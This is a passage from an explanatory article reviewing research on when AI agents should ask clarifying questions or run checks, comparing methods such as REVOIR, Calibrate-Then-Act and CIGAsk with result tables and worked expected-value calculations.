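The researchers set the penalty by giving the user an allowance of words to read and write. Messages within the allowance carry no penalty, and the penalty rises with each word over it.

The tests of REVOIR used ambiguous factual questions, with another language model playing the user. In one version the agent's answer was final, and in the other the user could correct it. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. "Information gain" is the same method, except that it uses certainty about the user's meaning instead of the quality of the answer.

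| Method | Questions, final answer | Correctness | Questions and corrections | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, 100-word budget | 1.94 | 0.537 | 2.24 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, 300-word budget | 5.18 | 0.550 | 3.63 | 0.569 |
| Information gain, 100-word budget | 1.96 | 0.526 | 3.63 | 0.560 |
| Information gain, 300-word budget | 8.18 | 0.529 | 9.25 | 0.556 |
| Asks until uncertainty is low enough | 3.86 | 0.522 | 11.86 | 0.541 |
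| Reasons before each step, no calculation | 3.80 | 0.541 | 5.09 | 0.568 |
| Answers at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |

REVOIR mainly helped by reducing the number of questions. With the smaller budget, it asked about half as many as the agent that reasoned without calculating, and its answers were about as good. It also processed four times as much text (10,600 tokens against 2,600), so it makes sense only if interrupting the user is much worse than using more computation. With the larger budget, REVOIR interrupted the user less when corrections were possible, because it could answer and be corrected instead of asking a question, while the other methods interrupted more.

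The uncertainty threshold also had to be tuned separately for each model and setting. On a scale where 1 means certainty, the best stopping point for Llama-3.1-70B rose from 0.25 when the answer was final to 0.85 when the user could correct it. For the 8B model, it fell from 0.65 to 0.45.

With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answering immediately with some reasoning beat every method that asked questions. The model's answers were long and covered several meanings, such as naming who played Santa in each version of the film. The scoring didn't penalize this, and a user might not mind it. If one answer suits every meaning, knowing which one the user meant wouldn't change what the agent should do. Few actions can be hedged this way, since an agent can't, for example, both migrate a database and wait.

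### How the agent represents its beliefs

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR with Llama-3.1-70B on making breakfast in a simulated kitchen for people with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. To estimate the value of asking a question, the agent wrote a plan, predicted the resulting state of the kitchen and judged which preferences the plan would satisfy. The table shows results for people whose preferences did not appear in training or in the examples.

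| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons before each step, no calculation | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| REVOIR, six complete profiles | 33.0% | 2.0 |
| REVOIR, separate probability for each preference | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| The same, with other people's preferences as examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Model trained to ask questions | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |

Calculation didn't help when the agent considered six complete profiles of what the person might like. But when the agent kept a separate probability for each of 16 preferences, it satisfied nearly as many preferences as an agent that asked ten times as many questions.

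However, the prompt for separate preferences also listed nine topics to consider, including side dishes, drinks and dietary restrictions, while the prompt for complete profiles mentioned only food preparation, ingredients and serving style. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the researchers' list. A similar list for migrations would probably include backups, and an agent with that list would already have avoided the most serious mistake in the example.

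### Giving the agent better probabilities

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) gave the model probabilities and left the calculation to its reasoning. In the first test, one of three boxes contains a prize worth 1. The agent can guess which box it is or open one to check, and opening a box multiplies the eventual payoff by a known factor.

In one game, the probabilities for boxes A, B and C are 4%, 68% and 28%, and each check cuts the payoff to a fifth. Guessing B is worth 0.68. If the agent checks B first and then guesses C if B is empty, it finds the prize 96% of the time but receives only 0.2:

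(0.68 + 0.28) × 0.2 = 0.192

The agent worked this out and guessed B. Checking first would have been better only if each check preserved more than about 71% of the payoff.

Over 100 such games, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, followed the best policy 94% of the time when it had the probabilities and 23% when it didn't. Much of this difference reflects missing information, since an agent without the probabilities can't know which box to favour. But the model also needed to reason about them, since it followed the best policy only 20% of the time when it had the probabilities but had to reply without reasoning first.

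For more realistic tasks, Ding and colleagues estimated the probabilities from past results. In one, the model answers factual questions and can search first, which reduces its payoff by a known amount. Its stated confidence was far too high, differing from its accuracy by about 62 percentage points on average. The researchers corrected this by comparing its confidence with its accuracy on other questions, which reduced the gap to 3 points. They also told the model how often it answered correctly after a search, which was a little under 60% of the time. If a search halves the payoff, it is therefore worthwhile only when the model has less than about a 29% chance of answering correctly without it.

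In the other task, the agent must read a data file whose format it doesn't know. It can test three features of the format, such as which character separates the columns, or run its code and see what happens. Parts of the filename hint at the format, and a tiny separate model trained on 1,400 examples used these hints to predict the features with 67% accuracy on average.

| Task | Payoff without the probabilities | Payoff with them |
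|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.476 | 0.625 |
| Factual questions | 0.283 | 0.293 |
| Data files | 0.229 | 0.240 |
| Data files, after training | 0.259 | 0.268 |

Outside the box game, the gains were only 3% to 5%. On the data files, the agent's behaviour changed more than its payoff did. An agent trained without the probabilities always ran a test before trying its code, even when the penalty for a failed attempt was small. The agents with probabilities tried the code directly more often when the penalty was small. The first agent, trained on payoffs alone, had learned a fixed habit even though its training data contained the same hints about filenames.

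### Training an agent to ask useful questions

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a model to ask by rewarding questions whose replies helped it reach the correct answer. Their method, CIGAsk, starts with a model that has studied about 1,300 example conversations:

1. The model makes five attempts at each request and can ask up to three questions per attempt. GPT-4o plays the user and knows what the request means.
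2. After each question, an unchanging copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with the user's reply and without it. The question earns a reward based on the difference.
3. At the end, the model earns a reward for the accuracy of its answer. It gains 0.3 for having asked about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one.
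4. Training makes the behaviour in the better attempts more likely.

The reward in step 2 is called *counterfactual information gain*:

0.3 × [ ln P(correct answer, with the reply) − ln P(correct answer, without it) ]

If a reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 60%, the question earns 0.3 × ln 3, or about 0.33.

A trained Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.795 for accuracy on questions about company accounts. The same model scored 0.581 when trained only on the example conversations, and 0.481 when a prompt let it choose whether to ask.

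| Version | Answer score | Asked about ambiguous requests | Asked about clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |
| CIGAsk without the reward for useful replies | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| CIGAsk without the reward for asking at the right time | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |

The trained model was much better at recognizing when to ask. But only about 16% of the requests were ambiguous, so roughly three in five of the requests it asked about were already clear. At that rate, an agent that can make only a few checks would waste many of them.

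Li and colleagues tested the trained model on two unfamiliar sets of general knowledge questions. It asked for clarification on 5.6% of the questions in one set and 9.4% in the other, and when it had to answer directly, it was as accurate as before training. These results show that the model didn't start asking about everything, but not whether it asked about the right questions. For the paper's other clarification tests, they trained the model again on each new dataset.

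The reward for useful replies also does not depend on the size of the loss. Suppose the "correct answer" in the migration is the best action, and the agent assigns the same probability to migrating being right as to the backup being complete. CIGAsk would reward a backup check and give nothing for checking the licence price. It would give the same reward if a bad backup caused a loss of 200 instead of 1,000, even though the check would then be worth 5.4 instead of 37.4. The method also caps the difference in logarithms at 2. Learning that the backup is bad would produce a difference of 3.2, so the cap reduces the reward for the one result that would change the agent's action.

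### Training an agent to notice a missing payoff

An agent also has to act correctly on what it knows, and small models often don't. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested six models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, the largest with 12 billion parameters. In one case, the model reads about a student who has failed every course and decides whether to provide academic support. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to support a student who then drops out costs 1,000. Supporting the student is right if the chance of dropping out is at least

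100 / (100 + 1,000) = 9.1%

The researchers first asked each model for this chance without mentioning any penalties for mistakes. They then presented the decision with different penalties, ranging from ten times larger for acting unnecessarily to ten times larger for failing to act. When the prompt asked only for a probability and an action, the models contradicted their own stated probability in a quarter to a half of decisions. Mentioning the penalties also changed the probabilities the models gave, although the evidence was the same.

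Yamin and colleagues trained each model on its original probability and the action that followed from it. Training on worked calculations reduced contradictions to under 2% for three of the larger models when the costs appeared in a familiar form. Models trained on short answers had similar error rates on five new subjects and on familiar ones. New ways of describing the costs, such as a bet instead of an intervention, led to more errors. When a whole class of descriptions was missing from training, models trained on short answers still contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of decisions.

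A second experiment replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence, such as a statement that arranging support takes 45 minutes. The model had to name the missing cost and decline to decide. With the short prompt, untrained models correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in 11% to 43% of cases. Training raised this to 85% for one of the smallest models and at least 93% for the others.

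Models trained to spot missing costs were worse at deciding when nothing was missing, so the researchers combined two models and fixed the routes between them in advance. The first model identifies any missing cost and stops. If nothing is missing, it passes the problem to the second model, which decides. This arrangement was the most accurate for five of the six models, with 88% to 99% of cases fully correct. For the migration, a developer could similarly fix which action follows each check, so that a failed backup test always leads to waiting. Such a system can't handle a problem that none of its routes covers.

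The training also teaches models not to decide whenever a cost is missing, which is sometimes wrong. Suppose the student has a 95% chance of dropping out and the agent doesn't know what unnecessary support would cost. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 950. Providing support has an expected cost of 5% of the unknown figure, so it is better unless that figure exceeds 19,000. An agent that knew support could never cost that much should provide it without checking. The models learned to recognize incomplete information, but not to work out whether the missing information could change the decision. They also didn't have to find the missing cost after naming it.

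### What an agent would have to supply for itself

These methods are easier to apply in a test than at work because the researchers supplied many of the inputs.

| Study | Possible facts | Probabilities | Payoffs | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, guessing games | Researchers | Model | Researchers | Researchers |
| Nguyen-Hien and colleagues | Model, with some prompting | Model | Model | Researchers |
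| Ding and colleagues | Researchers | Past results | Researchers | Researchers |
| Li and colleagues | Model | Not needed | Correct answers in the training data | Penalty for asking about clear requests |
| Yamin and colleagues | Researchers | Model | Researchers | No questions |

Dong and colleagues describe their questions as predefined when they discuss the limits of their work, but for the games they prompted the model to write the questions. The researchers did supply the possible answers and the prizes, which matter more to the calculation than the questions do. REVOIR comes closest to an agent that finds its own inputs, and its results depended heavily on how the agent listed the possibilities.

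Two of the studies varied the stakes. Dong and colleagues gave diagnoses ten times the payoff of animals, and Yamin and colleagues varied the severity of the two possible errors. Neither study had an agent choose between checking a likely but minor error and an unlikely but disastrous one, as the migrating agent must.

Considering only a few possibilities is especially risky when an agent is choosing which belief to recheck. The three beliefs in the migration can be true or false in eight combinations. The backup is complete in the four most likely ones, which have a combined probability of 96%. An agent that considered only those four would value the backup check at zero. If it also considered a fifth, with a bad backup, low traffic and an unchanged price, it would put the chance of a bad backup at 1.4% and value the check at about 13, compared with 37.4 if it considered all eight.

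Keeping a separate probability for each belief, as in the better version of the breakfast test, would preserve the full 4%. But that version valued each question by drawing only four random combinations of preferences. A problem with a 4% chance appears in at least one of four draws only 15% of the time, so the agent would usually value the backup check as if the backup were certain to be complete. A developer can avoid this by having the program calculate the payoffs for both a complete and an incomplete backup every time and weight them by their probabilities.
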